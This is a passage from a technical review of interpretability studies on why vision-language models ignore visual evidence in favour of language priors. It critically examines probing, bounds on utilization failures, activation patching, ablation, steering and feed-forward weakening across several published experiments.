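| Measure | CLIP similarity (%) | Always "present" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.0 | 81.7 |
| Precision | 83.7 | 81.7 |
| Recall | 98.3 | 100 |
| F1 | 90.4 | 89.9 |

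Ren and colleagues conclude that the encoder can detect objects in the cases where LLaVA hallucinates, but their result is weak evidence that it distinguishes present from absent objects. The check answered "present" about 96 percent of the time and did hardly better than the constant rule. When the object was absent, the published figures imply that the check was right only about 15 percent of the time. Most of LLaVA's errors in these cases were denials of present objects, so they weren't object hallucinations in the usual sense.

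As further evidence for a language prior, Ren and colleagues compared LLaVA's next-token probabilities with those of its language model given only the text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two averaged 0.46 for wrong answers and 1.20 for right ones. The probabilities would also be similar if the encoder had lost the visual evidence, so the comparison doesn't distinguish a representation failure from a utilization failure.

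NoLan subtracts the text-only scores, much as VCD subtracts the scores for a noisy image. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE by up to 6.45 points. The experiments followed VCD's setup, so a general shift toward answering "yes" could explain some of this gain too.

### Models that do worse than their encoders

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap between encoders and full models. They paired four encoders with the same language model and kept the encoders frozen, so each encoder was identical inside and outside the full model. The questions depended more on visual details than on knowledge. In one task, a dot marks a point in one picture, and the model has to choose the corresponding point from four labeled dots in another.

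For this task, the researchers read the encoder's output by choosing the dot whose patch vector was most similar to that of the reference dot. This requires no training. Only the depth task used a trained readout. These are the results for CLIP, in percent:

| Task | Encoder readout | Full model | Full model, blank image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 25 |
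| Match points in two views of a scene | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 | 25 |
| Choose the closer object | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 50 |
| Match parts with the same function | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 25 |
| Match art styles | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 | 50 |
| Find the picture of a different object | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 | 25–33 |

On most tasks, the full model did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. Better encoders didn't reliably improve the full model. DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it wasn't the best on any of them.

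Fu and colleagues then repeated the readouts after the connector and at each layer of the language model. Accuracy generally held up, though for DINOv2 it dropped sharply on two tasks at the last layer. They point out that a failed readout would not have meant the information was gone, because the language model might extract it in another way.

The comparison still favors the encoder, because the researchers told the readout which patches to compare and how, while the full model had to find the dots, connect them to their letters and work out what to compare. The researchers also trained up to ten extra vectors, placed before the prompt, on 1,000 examples of a task. This improved accuracy only slightly, so a poorly worded prompt doesn't explain the gap. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or connector. This supports a utilization failure,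 but that category includes failures to carry out the task as well as failures to retrieve a visual fact.

### Estimating the share of utilization failures

Veikherman and colleagues estimated how many of a model's errors occur even though its visual tokens contain the evidence. They used 6,074 photographs in which people had outlined objects and labeled their attributes. LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" by choosing from a list of 11 colors, 15 materials or 5 shapes.

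Their probe, VELens, works with ranks:

1. It applies the logit lens to each visual token inside the object's box, at every layer.
2. It calculates the share of competing words that rank below the right answer.
3. It averages these shares over the box, which leaves one number per layer.
4. A linear probe uses these numbers to decide whether evidence for the answer is present.

Suppose that in one patch of the blue banana, "yellow" ranks 120th in the vocabulary, "blue" ranks 300th and the other nine colors rank lower. "Blue" outranks nine of the ten other colors, so the patch scores 0.9. The real calculation also includes variants of each word, such as capitalized ones.

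A second probe checks whether the model represents the object in that region. Veikherman and colleagues count the evidence as present only if both probes detect it. The best combination scored 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The probes detected both kinds of evidence in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's, which are the estimated shares of utilization failures. But VELens tests one candidate answer at a time and might detect evidence for both "blue" and "yellow" in the same banana, so a positive result doesn't mean the visual evidence favored the right answer.

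### Bounds for an imperfect probe

A probe can miss evidence that is there or detect evidence that isn't. Veikherman and colleagues therefore derived limits on the true share of utilization failures, which we can call u. Among the model's errors, the probe's rate of finding nothing is

P(nothing found) = P(nothing found | evidence) × u + P(nothing found | no evidence) × (1 − u)

The first term on the right can't be negative, so

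P(nothing found) ≥ P(nothing found | no evidence) × (1 − u)

Nobody knows how often the probe finds nothing when the evidence is truly missing. As a substitute, the researchers add noise to the object and measure how often the probe finds nothing then. They assume that this rate is no higher than the unknown one, because noise only weakens the evidence. This gives a lower bound:

u ≥ 1 − P(nothing found, original image) / P(nothing found, noisy object)

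For an upper bound, they make the object stand out by blurring its surroundings. They assume that the probe detects evidence in the original image, when it is there, at least as often as it detects evidence in this altered version:

u ≤ P(evidence found, original image) / P(evidence found, blurred surroundings)

Take 1,000 errors, with these invented results:

| Image | Evidence found | Nothing found |
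|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 200 |
| Noisy object | 500 | 500 |
| Blurred surroundings | 900 | 100 |

The simple estimate is 80 percent. The lower bound is 1 − 200/500, or 60 percent, and the upper bound is 800/900, or about 89 percent. The lower bound comes from limiting the number of errors without evidence. If the probe finds nothing in at least half of them, and it has 200 negative results in total, there are at most 400 such errors, which leaves at least 600 utilization failures.

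If the assumption is wrong, the bound can be far off. Suppose the probe returns a negative result for only a quarter of the errors without evidence. The 200 negative results could then come from 800 such errors, and the true share of utilization failures could be as low as 20 percent.

The lower bounds were 77.5 percent for LLaVA and 61.0 percent for Qwen. The upper bounds were not very informative, because blurring the surroundings hardly increased the probe's detection rate. For the lower bounds, the researchers used moderate noise that left the objects identifiable. The published figures imply that the probe found nothing in roughly 69 percent of the noisy versions for LLaVA and 77 percent for Qwen. The lower bounds therefore hold only if the probe finds nothing at least that often when the evidence is truly missing.

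This is open to doubt because the probe can mistake an association for evidence of the color. Suppose a banana is yellow, the encoder loses its color, and the model answers "green." The probe may still find "yellow" in the visual tokens because they represent a banana. Noise hides the banana's shape too, so it would suppress these false detections. The probe would then fail to detect the color more often in noisy images than in clean images whose color the encoder lost, and the lower bound would be too high. Testing only objects with unusual colors, such as blue bananas, would largely avoid this problem.

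### Whether the probe has learned the task

A probe can also succeed by learning the answers during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this in probes of language models. As a control task, they gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe that learns them must be memorizing which label belongs to which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

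As a control for a color probe, a researcher could assign each kind of object an arbitrary label, so that all bananas are "red" and all chairs "green." A probe that predicts these labels in new photographs must be identifying the objects and applying the labels it memorized. It could learn that bananas are "yellow" in the same way. A probe that scores 90 percent on the real colors and 40 percent on the control therefore provides much better evidence that the vectors contain the color than one that scores 92 and 88 percent.

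VELens has less room to memorize than many probes because it receives only one number per layer. Veikherman and colleagues also trained it on all but one value of an attribute, such as color, and tested it on the value left out. It still did better than the alternatives, and memorized answers would not help with a new color. However, this test doesn't rule out associations already in the visual tokens.

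A different method avoids training on the unusual fact. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, trained a network to redraw images from the visual tokens at the last layer of a language model. The network was trained only on ordinary photographs, so any bias it learned should favor four-legged animals. They then gave it visual tokens from the edited animals in VLMs-are-Biased, and two people counted the legs in the redrawn images. The unusual number of legs appeared in 93.4 percent of the images for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and in 97.8 percent for both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B. The three models answered almost none of the questions about these animals correctly.

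This is strong evidence that the encoder and connector didn't lose the extra leg. But the fact that people can count the leg in a redrawn image doesn't mean the model internally represents the number five. The models may fail to count the legs even without a prior for four.

### Boxes and answer lists

VELens also has an easier task than the model because it is given the object's box and doesn't have to find the object itself. The models received the same answer list as VELens, so the list doesn't explain the gap. But as with the Pale Tussock Moth, VELens only has to check for evidence of the right answer, which is easier than choosing that answer over the others, as the model must.

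The probe for the object addresses part of this concern, since it tests whether the model represents the object in the right region. Liu et al. (*Seeing but Not Believing*, 2026) provide evidence that models can often find the region themselves. They used attention in the deeper layers to select the relevant part of the image and masked the rest, which improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without further training.

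### When a failed probe is misleading

A test of 3D reasoning from October 2026 shows how much the choice of probe matters. Each object consists of 10 to 15 colored blocks and is shown from two opposite sides, and the model must report how many blocks of each color it contains. People got every count right for 93.3 percent of the objects, the best model for 7.2 percent, and Qwen3.5-27B for 3.0 percent.

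The researchers first averaged each view's patch vectors and trained probes on 100 objects. Across 14 encoders, these probes recovered all the counts for at most 3.5 percent of the objects. The researchers then used 800 training objects and a probe that learned which patches to weight. This probe recovered all the counts for 61.7 percent of the objects from the output of Qwen3.5-27B's encoder, and for 65.0 percent after the connector. The information was present in the encoder's output, so the low initial scores did not reflect a representation failure. The first probes missed it because of the averaging, the small training set or both.

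The gap between 65.0 and 3.0 percent also overstates how badly the language model uses what it receives, because only the probe had been trained on the task. When the researchers fine-tuned the language model on 800 examples, with the encoder and connector frozen, it got 68.6 percent right, so the improvement evidently did not require a better encoder.

Even after this training, the model didn't use the counts consistently. When asked which colors were most common, it was right 35.0 percent of the time from the images and 74.2 percent when given its own counts as text. Presenting the blocks as separate flat tiles raised the original model's accuracy on the counts from 3.0 to 52.4 percent, so the 3D views made the color information harder to use.

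### From readable to used

A probe can also detect a fact that the model doesn't use in its answer. The visual tokens might encode an object's color in a form that no attention head retrieves, or the model might use the color only for other questions.

Veikherman and colleagues tested whether the model could use the evidence by increasing its attention to the object's box. They multiplied the attention weight on the box's visual tokens by about 7.4, then rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors in which the probes had detected the evidence and 12 percent of the other errors. It also made 4.74 percent of the previously correct answers wrong.

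The difference supports the diagnosis, since more attention should help mainly when there is evidence to retrieve. But about three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, perhaps because more attention was not enough to overcome a strong prior or because some detections were false. The 12 percent of errors corrected without detected evidence suggests that the probes also missed some evidence, though a few wrong answers may have become right by chance.

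Li and colleagues tested whether models can follow or ignore an image on request. In their benchmark, WhatIfVis, a model sees an image that contradicts common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. It answers the same question twice, once when told to consider only the image and once when told to ignore it. On average, six models favored the right answer under both instructions in 14.7 percent of cases. The average was 43.4 percent when a sentence stated the unusual fact instead of an image showing it.

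Nearly all of this difference came from the instruction to follow the evidence. The models followed sentences 73.9 percent of the time and images 45.7 percent of the time, but they ignored the two about equally well. However, a sentence states the answer directly, while an image may require the model to count legs or interpret a balance scale.

Li and colleagues could also shift the models toward the image or the prior by setting one component of the running vector to a fixed value. This raised the average from 14.7 to 37.7 percent without any instruction, while setting a random component gave 5.9 percent. A change inside the language model can therefore make it rely more on visual evidence. Fine-tuning raised the average further, to 52.7 percent, but helped less with counts and weights. The redrawn animals show that the extra legs were there, but getting the model to use them was harder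 than getting it to use colors or places.

### Trouble between the parts

An encoder and a language model may each represent a concept that the connection between them fails to carry. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that this is common because images and text organize concepts differently. In one example, two photographs of small birds on branches have nearly identical captions, with a similarity of 0.97 out of 1, but the images have a similarity of −0.06.

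They ask when a linear map can turn each concept's image vector v into its text vector w. Such a map exists exactly when every linear relation among the image vectors also holds among the text vectors. For instance, if

v(zebra) = v(horse) + v(stripes)

then the same equation has to hold for w. Gideoni and colleagues tested relations of this kind with analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman." Text models ranked the right concept among their top ten more than 75 percent of the time, and vision models less than 45 percent. The paper concludes that no linear map can align the two.

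That conclusion is too strong for a connector, which maps images to text. The theorem rules out such a map if a relation holds for images but not for text, but the test mainly found analogies that hold only for text. In those cases, a map from images to text can discard the differences that break the analogy in the images, while a map from text to images would be impossible. The analogies are also only approximate, and many connectors aren't linear.

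The paper's training experiment is better evidence. Gideoni and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B after removing certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas, from its paired images and text. Its encoder had already learned to classify these objects from images, and its language model had already learned the words. This model named the missing concepts in 21.5 percent of the test images, compared with 87.3 percent for a model trained on the full data. The missing pairs caused the difference, although training on captions without the word "pizza" may also have made the model less likely to output that word.

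Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 LLaVA models with different encoders. Those whose encoders were more similar to the language model tended to do better on four benchmarks of common visual failures, including VLMs-are-Biased. On two reasoning benchmarks, similarity had almost no correlation with performance. The researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that better alignment would reduce the failures.

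Errors of this kind could make the probe and the logit lens disagree. A probe trained on labeled pictures of pizza might detect pizza in the visual tokens, while the logit lens might not rank "pizza" highly because the connector never learned to link the picture to the word. The visual tokens would still contain the evidence, so the error would be a utilization failure, and the remedy would be more paired examples instead of a new encoder.

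## Swapping and disabling internal parts

Activation patching and ablation can show whether a model's answer relies on the color that a probe finds in its internal states. The results of both methods depend heavily on which states researchers replace and what they replace them with.

### Patching and ablation on the blue banana

Suppose a model answers "blue" for the blue banana and "yellow" for the same banana in yellow. Patching can trace how the color reaches the answer:

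1. In the *donor run*, the model sees the yellow banana, and the researcher saves its running vectors at every layer and position.
2. In the *receiver run*, the model gets the same question about the blue banana and answers "blue."
3. In the *patched run*, the model processes the blue banana again up to, say, layer 12. There the researcher overwrites the vectors at certain positions with the saved ones, and the remaining layers finish the computation.

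A change in the answer from "blue" to "yellow" counts as a flip. Some studies instead measure how much the margin between the two answers changes, which can reveal effects too small to change the answer.

The result depends heavily on which positions the researcher overwrites. If the researcher overwrites only the last position, the visual tokens still come from the blue banana, and attention heads in later layers can retrieve the color from them. Overwriting all the visual tokens removes that source, although the words of the question may already have picked up some of the color. If the researcher overwrites every position, the later layers receive only the donor's vectors, so the first word of the answer must be the donor's.

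The direction of the swap also matters, because the steps above can only turn a right answer into a wrong one. To learn what would correct a wrong "yellow," a researcher needs a receiver run with that error and a donor run in which the model outputs "blue," such as a run with the same photograph and a question that the model answers correctly.

In ablation, which needs no donor, the researcher replaces the output of a head or feed-forward layer with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and runs the model on the blue banana image. If the answer changes from "yellow" to "blue," the component caused the error in the counterfactual sense. Zeros may be unlike anything the component normally produces, so they can disturb later layers in ways unrelated to the error. Using the average avoids most of this problem and still removes the information specific to this image.

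### Patching every token

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested ten models on 493 pictures of recolored objects. By their measure, which compares the final logits of the two colors, the models favored the color in the image in 58 to 96 percent of cases. The team then patched nine of the models on 100 images each, with the normal image as donor and the recolored one as receiver. This is how often the answer changed from the image's color to the usual one:

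| Positions replaced | Flips (%) |
|---|---|
| All positions | 60–84 |
| All visual tokens | 51–84 |
| All text tokens | 0–2 |
| Last position only | 0–1 |

Replacing every position at a layer reproduces the donor run, so the first row mainly measures how often a model says "blue" for a blue banana and "yellow" for a yellow one. Patching any other layer should have given the same first words, so the row is not strong evidence for the study's conclusion that the patched layer determines whether the answer follows the image or the prior.

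None of the 900 patches changed an answer toward the image's color, which the study interprets as a one-way causal effect. However, the donor image was always the normal one, so a change toward "blue" would have required the model to call the yellow banana blue.

The second row is more informative. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, at layer 12 of 32, replacing only the visual tokens flipped 77 answers, compared with 78 when all positions were replaced. The color information that determined the answer was evidently still in the visual tokens at that depth. In Qwen2-VL-7B, at layer 18 of 28, the figures were 57 and 82, so some of the color information had probably reached the text positions by then. But replacing all the visual tokens is close to replacing the picture. Because a flip requires the model to have originally answered "blue," these experiments also can't explain why it sometimes answers "yellow."

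### Whether the failures encode the color

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured the distance between a model's internal states for the recolored and normal images, as an indication of how strongly the model registers the change. They then compared this distance in successes and failures. Across the ten models, the average distance in successes was 0.81 to 1.20 times that in failures. Six models showed no significant difference. In failures, the distance was larger for three of the other four models and about 16 percent smaller for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

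They also trained linear probes for seven models. The probes already scored at least 0.86 (0.5 is chance) about a tenth of the way through the layers. Their average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between successes and failures. In LLaVA-NeXT this similarity means little, because the probe's confidence was only about 0.52 in both groups. They suggest that probes trained on specific color labels would be a better test, since the existing ones may detect something else that comes with the edit.

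The comparison supports the view that many of these failures are utilization failures, as does Veikherman and colleagues' estimate that such failures make up most errors in two models. But the comparison doesn't show that the evidence was strong enough, because successes and failures can have equally strong evidence, as with the banana, and stronger evidence could still correct the failures.

The study's other main result is that the logit gap between the two colors at the final layer predicts success. Across seven models, the rank correlation was 0.847, compared with 0.198 for the distance measure. But the study defines success as a higher final logit for the image's color, so a model succeeds exactly when this gap is positive. Models with a larger average gap are almost certain to succeed more often, and the correlation does not show which component produces the gap.

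A smaller test in the same study is better evidence. InternVL2-26B favored the image's color for 55 to 57 percent of 100 images when the question began "Can you tell me" or "Describe," but for more than 76 percent with the other wordings. If the visual tokens come before the question, as in most designs, they are identical for every wording. So for at least 19 of the 100 images, the tokens held enough information for the right choice, but the language model failed to use it under some wordings.

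### Pushing the model toward the image

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried to correct errors by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal states. They used the average difference between the states for recolored and normal images, and added it at every position. On 293 new images, this raised the share of answers that followed the image by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points in three models. Adjusting separate features of the states raised it by 2.0 to 3.8 points.

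The gains depended on the layer. In InternVL2-8B, the second method corrected 14 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong when applied at layer 3, but neither method gained more than 0.3 points at layer 26. The study concludes that steering must happen before the competition between image and prior begins.

Alternatively, the visual evidence may have been too weak. Amplifying the effect of the edit at layer 3 is a little like giving the model a better encoder. But the vector is an average over objects of many colors, so it can't add "blue" in particular. It may just signal that something in the picture looks unusual.

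### The right answer in the middle layers

Zhang (2026) reached nearly the opposite result about patching in *Encoded but Disconnected*. Zhang applied the logit lens to the last position for 200 wrong answers from each of three models on POPE's adversarial questions. An error counted as "encoded" if the right answer was the top token in at least one of a range of middle layers. By this definition, 74.5 percent of the errors were encoded for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 91.0 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 68.5 percent for InternVL3-8B.

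These figures are hard to interpret because there are only two possible answers and many layers to search. The ranges covered 13, 12 and 21 layers. If the right answer had a 10 percent chance of ranking first in each layer, and the layers were independent, it would rank first in at least one layer in 72 percent of cases with 12 layers (1 − 0.9¹²) and 89 percent with 21. Neighboring layers are not independent, so the real rate of accidental matches could be much lower. A useful comparison would be how often the wrong answer ranks first in some middle layer when the model's final answer is right.

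A simpler explanation for the matches may be that the middle layers lean toward "yes" for every picture. They favored "yes" in 95 to 100 percent of cases where a model wrongly said "no," but favored "no" in less than 5 percent of cases where it wrongly said "yes." In LLaVA, for example, 148 of the 200 errors were a wrong "no," and all 148 counted as encoded. That is 74 percent of the errors, which accounts for almost the entire published figure.

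Zhang's attempt to use the encoded answers supports the same conclusion. Adding the scores from layer 12 to LLaVA's final scores corrected 122 of 142 encoded errors. It also corrected 6 of the 7 wrong "no" answers without an encoded "yes," but none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers. The addition seems to have pushed the model toward "yes" whether or not it had encoded the right answer.

### Patching one token at a time

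Zhang next tested whether the middle layers affect the final answer. The receiver was always a question that the model had answered incorrectly, and the donor was a different question that it had answered correctly. Zhang patched one position at a time: the first token, the last visual token or the last token of the question. At the most effective combination of layer and position, patching corrected the receiver's answer in 0 of 50 pairs for LLaVA, 0 of 44 for Qwen and 1 of 50 for InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer does not cause the final one.

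The choice of donors made this result likely. To avoid just copying over the donor's answer, Zhang required the two questions to have opposite right answers. Suppose the model wrongly answers "no" when asked about a chair. The donor must then be a question whose right answer is "no," and because the model answered it correctly, it answered "no" there too. Copying states from a run that ends in "no" is unlikely to switch the model's answer to "yes," whatever role the encoded "yes" plays.

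Zhang also patched individual attention heads and reported no flips in 12,600 attempts with Qwen. The test's coverage is unclear because the stated numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs multiply to 100,800 rather than 12,600.

One exception was head 2 in layer 20 of InternVL3. Patching it corrected 13 of 50 errors, and 16 of 50 in a second sample. In the second sample, a random vector of the same size corrected 7 errors, zeros corrected 5, and patching another head in the same layer corrected none. Part of the patch's effect may therefore come from disrupting the head rather than from anything specific in the donor's states. The head attends almost entirely to its own position and doesn't write "yes" or "no" directly.

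### Why the two patching results differ

Patching changed most answers for Nooralahzadeh and colleagues but almost none for Zhang. Where their methods overlap, though, both found that replacing the last position in the middle layers has hardly any effect. Zhang never replaced all the visual tokens at once. The last visual token is only one of 576 in LLaVA-1.5, and the evidence for a chair is probably elsewhere. The donor runs also differed, since those used by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues usually ended in a different word.

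Another experiment shows how the important positions change with depth. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, asked two models about objects in 500 photographs and recorded the probability of "yes." They added noise to each image, then restored one set of internal states at a time from the run with the clean image. Their measure of success was

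recovery rate = (P with restored states − P with noise) / (P with clean image − P with noise)

If the probability of "yes" is 0.9 with the clean image, 0.3 with noise and 0.6 after restoring some states, the recovery rate is 0.3/0.6, or 50 percent.

Restoring the running vectors of the visual tokens had the strongest effect in roughly the first ten layers. From about layer 18 on, restoring the running vector at the last position had the strongest effect. In the layers between, the important step was attention from the last position. This is consistent with heads in the middle layers collecting evidence from the visual tokens, which would explain why replacing the vector at the last position earlier has so little effect.

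The experiment asked only about objects that were present, so it traces how a model arrives at a correct "yes," not how it hallucinates. Anything that generally pushes the model toward "yes" would also count as recovery. Li and colleagues used the results to design a remedy that adds the outputs of important middle layers to later ones, which raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on adversarial POPE questions from 79.0 to 85.2 percent. But a separate study, *FADE*, reports 85.1 percent for the unmodified model when it always picks its most probable token. As with VCD, the gain may come from a weak baseline.

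### When the edit reaches the last position

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) patched only the last position, but at every layer. They used 197 image pairs from VLMs-are-Biased, such as an ostrich with two legs and an edited one with three. The receiver run used the normal image and the donor run used the edited one. They measured how far each patch moved the margin toward the edited count in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0.

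The effect was negligible in layers 4 to 10 and only 0.067 at the start of layer 27. The attention step in that layer raised it to 0.227, and the feed-forward step barely changed it, leaving it at 0.223. It reached 0.301 at the final layer. Attention in layer 27 therefore carried roughly half of the edit's total effect to the last position.

The total shift of 0.301 is small, multiplying the odds of "three" over "two" by e^0.301, or about 1.35. The donor run was right for only 6 of the 197 edited images, so patching could not have produced many correct answers. A little visual evidence arrives through attention in layer 27, but the experiment doesn't show that this layer contains the prior or suppresses the evidence.

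Combining patches with probes gave the more important result. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly gave the familiar count, a probe at the last position favored the correct, edited count in some intermediate layer 49.8 percent of the time. Yet replacing the states at that position had little effect until the late layers. The edited count was often readable there before it had much influence on the answer, as we'd expect in a utilization failure.

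Zhou and colleagues also swapped whole layers between the original model and a copy fine-tuned on edited images. Accuracy on the edited images rose from 11.6 to 65.2 percent as they replaced more of the final layers, but only to 24.3 percent when they replaced just the middle ones. The training images came from the same benchmark, so the gains may reflect memorized answers as well as better use of the image.

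### Disabling the heads behind "usually"

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* used ablation to look for the source of answers based on prior knowledge. The image always showed a recolored object, such as a blue strawberry, and only the question changed. The question was either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?" The analysis included only cases where the model correctly answered "blue" to the first and "red" to the second.

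The researchers copied each head's output at the last position from a donor run to the other run and selected the heads that most strongly carried over the donor's answer. Then they set the outputs of all the selected heads to zero. For the main result, they disabled 1.6 to 3.8 percent of heads. The published range of 2.5 to 4.8 percent also includes heads with the opposite effect.

The table shows how many answers changed. For the last two columns, the researchers instead selected the heads by keeping the question fixed and varying the image.

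| Model | Heads disabled | "Usually" answers changed (%) | "Here" answers changed (%) | "Usually," image-selected heads (%) | "Here," image-selected heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
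| PaliGemma-10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

The study concludes that models follow the image by default and need a few specific heads to override it with prior knowledge. The ablation has a large effect, but the prompts called for prior knowledge. "Red" was the correct answer when the question included "usually," so these heads may help the model follow the instruction to ignore the image. They may not cause a model to answer "red" wrongly when the question is about *this* strawberry, and the study excluded all such errors.

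The last two columns also weaken the claim that visual answers don't depend on specific heads. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, disabling the image-selected heads changed far more "here" answers than "usually" answers. The study emphasizes that even 40.6 percent is well below the 68 to 96 percent in the main test. Still, which answers seem fragile depends on how the researchers choose the heads.

The study found most of the same heads when it repeated the selection on 17 to 33 unusual images per model that didn't involve color, such as a snowplow clearing sand. Disabling the newly selected group changed 38.1 to 59.3 percent of the knowledge-based answers and 3.7 to 14.3 percent of the visual ones. These questions also contrasted "generally" with "here," so the result is consistent with a general mechanism for following that instruction.

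### Disabling the heads that copy a false count

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* examines false information that came from prompts overstating the number of objects in an image. The study used these prompts only with images whose objects the model had counted correctly when asked directly. The researchers replaced each attention head's output with its average, one head at a time, and ranked the heads by how often this restored the true count. They then disabled the top 3 heads in Qwen2-VL-7B and the top 10 in the other two models.

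| Result | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, before → after | Qwen2-VL-7B, before → after | Janus-Pro-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the false count | 42.6 → 1.4 | 56.5 → 3.2 | 64.1 → 10.2 |
| Gives the true count | 45.7 → 77.8 | 37.7 → 70.7 | 30.5 → 70.9 |
| Right when asked directly | 76.9 → 81.2 | 78.5 → 79.3 | 80.3 → 79.4 |

The model could count the objects, but a false prompt led it to give another number. Disabling a few attention heads usually restored the true number, even though the image, encoder and connector stayed the same. This is some of the clearest evidence for utilization failures from any ablation.

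The most influential head in each model was in the first layer of the language model. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision encoders but the same language model, Qwen2, and they shared five of their top ten heads. This suggests that the copying comes from the language model and was largely in place before visual training.

Disabling the same heads also helped when the prompt named a false color, for example by asking the model to describe a purple banana. The share of responses that gave the right color rose from 1.0 to 79.2 percent for LLaVA-OneVision, from 20.3 to 70.1 for Qwen2-VL and from 14.8 to 45.1 for Janus-Pro. With the heads disabled, between 10 and 16 percent of responses named no color. The study counts these as successes too, although they don't show that the model used the image.

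These errors are utilization failures but not prior overrides, because the heads copy what the user wrote. The same heads might not contribute when the model answers "yellow" to a neutral question about a blue banana.

### Weakening the feed-forward layers

*FADE* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the language prior to the feed-forward layers. The researchers applied the logit lens before and after each step of LLaVA-1.5-7B to measure how far that step moved the margin toward the right answer. They used 50 adversarial POPE questions, of which the model answered 40 correctly and 10 incorrectly.

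| Final answer | All attention steps | All feed-forward steps | Feed-forward, layers 16–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (40) | +1.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |
| Wrong (10) | +0.8 | −2.0 | −3.5 |

In their interpretation, attention gathers visual evidence for the right answer in both groups, and the feed-forward steps in layers 16 to 22 sometimes override that evidence with a prior. But those steps pushed much harder toward the right answer when the model was right. These steps may simply amplify whichever answer is already ahead.

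The totals also have to be negative for wrong answers. The steps add up to the change in the margin from the first layer to the last, so if the model starts without a strong preference and ends with the wrong answer, some steps must have pushed it there. The sample, which includes only ten errors, suggests which steps did, but it doesn't show whether they added a prior or passed on weak visual evidence.

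The FADE method multiplies the output of selected feed-forward layers by 1 − α. For POPE, Guo and colleagues used layer 18 and α = 0.6, which leaves 40 percent of that layer's output. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on random questions rose by 0.2 to 0.7 points on all three image collections. On adversarial questions, where the method should help most if it weakens a language prior, accuracy rose by 0.1 points on one collection and fell by 0.9 and 0.4 points on the others.

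The results for captions were mixed. The share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 49.8 to 46.6 percent, but the share of present objects that the captions mentioned also fell, from 80.6 to 78.7 percent. In InstructBLIP, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 38.5 to 14.0 percent. But the share of InternVL3-8B's captions with a hallucinated object rose slightly, from 29.2 to 31.0 percent. The best setting of α ranged from 0.02 for a general test of perception to 1.0, which disables the layer entirely, for captions.

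### Where each study places the prior

The studies seem to put the prior in different parts of the model, but they aren't all looking for the same thing:

| Study | What competes with the image | Where the study locates it |
|---|---|---|
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | The object's usual color | No single component; the outcome appears in the final logits |
| Zhang | A tendency toward "yes" or "no" | No single component |
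| *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* | The usual color, when the question asks for it | A few heads, mostly in the second half of the model |
| *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* | A false number in the prompt | A few heads, many in the first layers |
| Guo and colleagues | Whatever favors the wrong answer | Feed-forward layers 16–22 of 32 |
| Zhou and colleagues | The familiar count | Late layers, after weak visual evidence arrives |

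A false number has to come from the prompt, which would explain why early heads copy it. The prompt doesn't state the usual color of a strawberry, so the model has to recall it. The same model can therefore have both early copying heads and late knowledge heads.

The role of the feed-forward layers is harder to settle. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, disabling the feed-forward layers that most supported the "usually" answers changed 74.0 percent of these answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B but 28.8 percent in the 7B version. The same selection method found no such layers in LLaVA-NeXT or PaliGemma. These results don't rule out FADE's explanation for LLaVA-1.5, but they are a reason not to assume that the same layers hold the prior in every model.

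The blue banana case calls for disabling a component while the model wrongly answers a neutral question about the image, then checking whether the right color replaces the usual one. None of these experiments did exactly that. FADE comes closest, with questions about whether objects were present, and its effect on those questions was small.

### Backup components and side effects

A component can matter even if disabling it doesn't change the model's answer. Suppose the evidence for "blue" is 1 and two heads each add 2 to the score of "yellow." The margin for "blue" is 1 − 4 = −3. Disabling either head raises it to −1, and the model still outputs "yellow." Disabling both raises it to +1, and the model outputs "blue." A researcher who disabled one head at a time and checked only the answer would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

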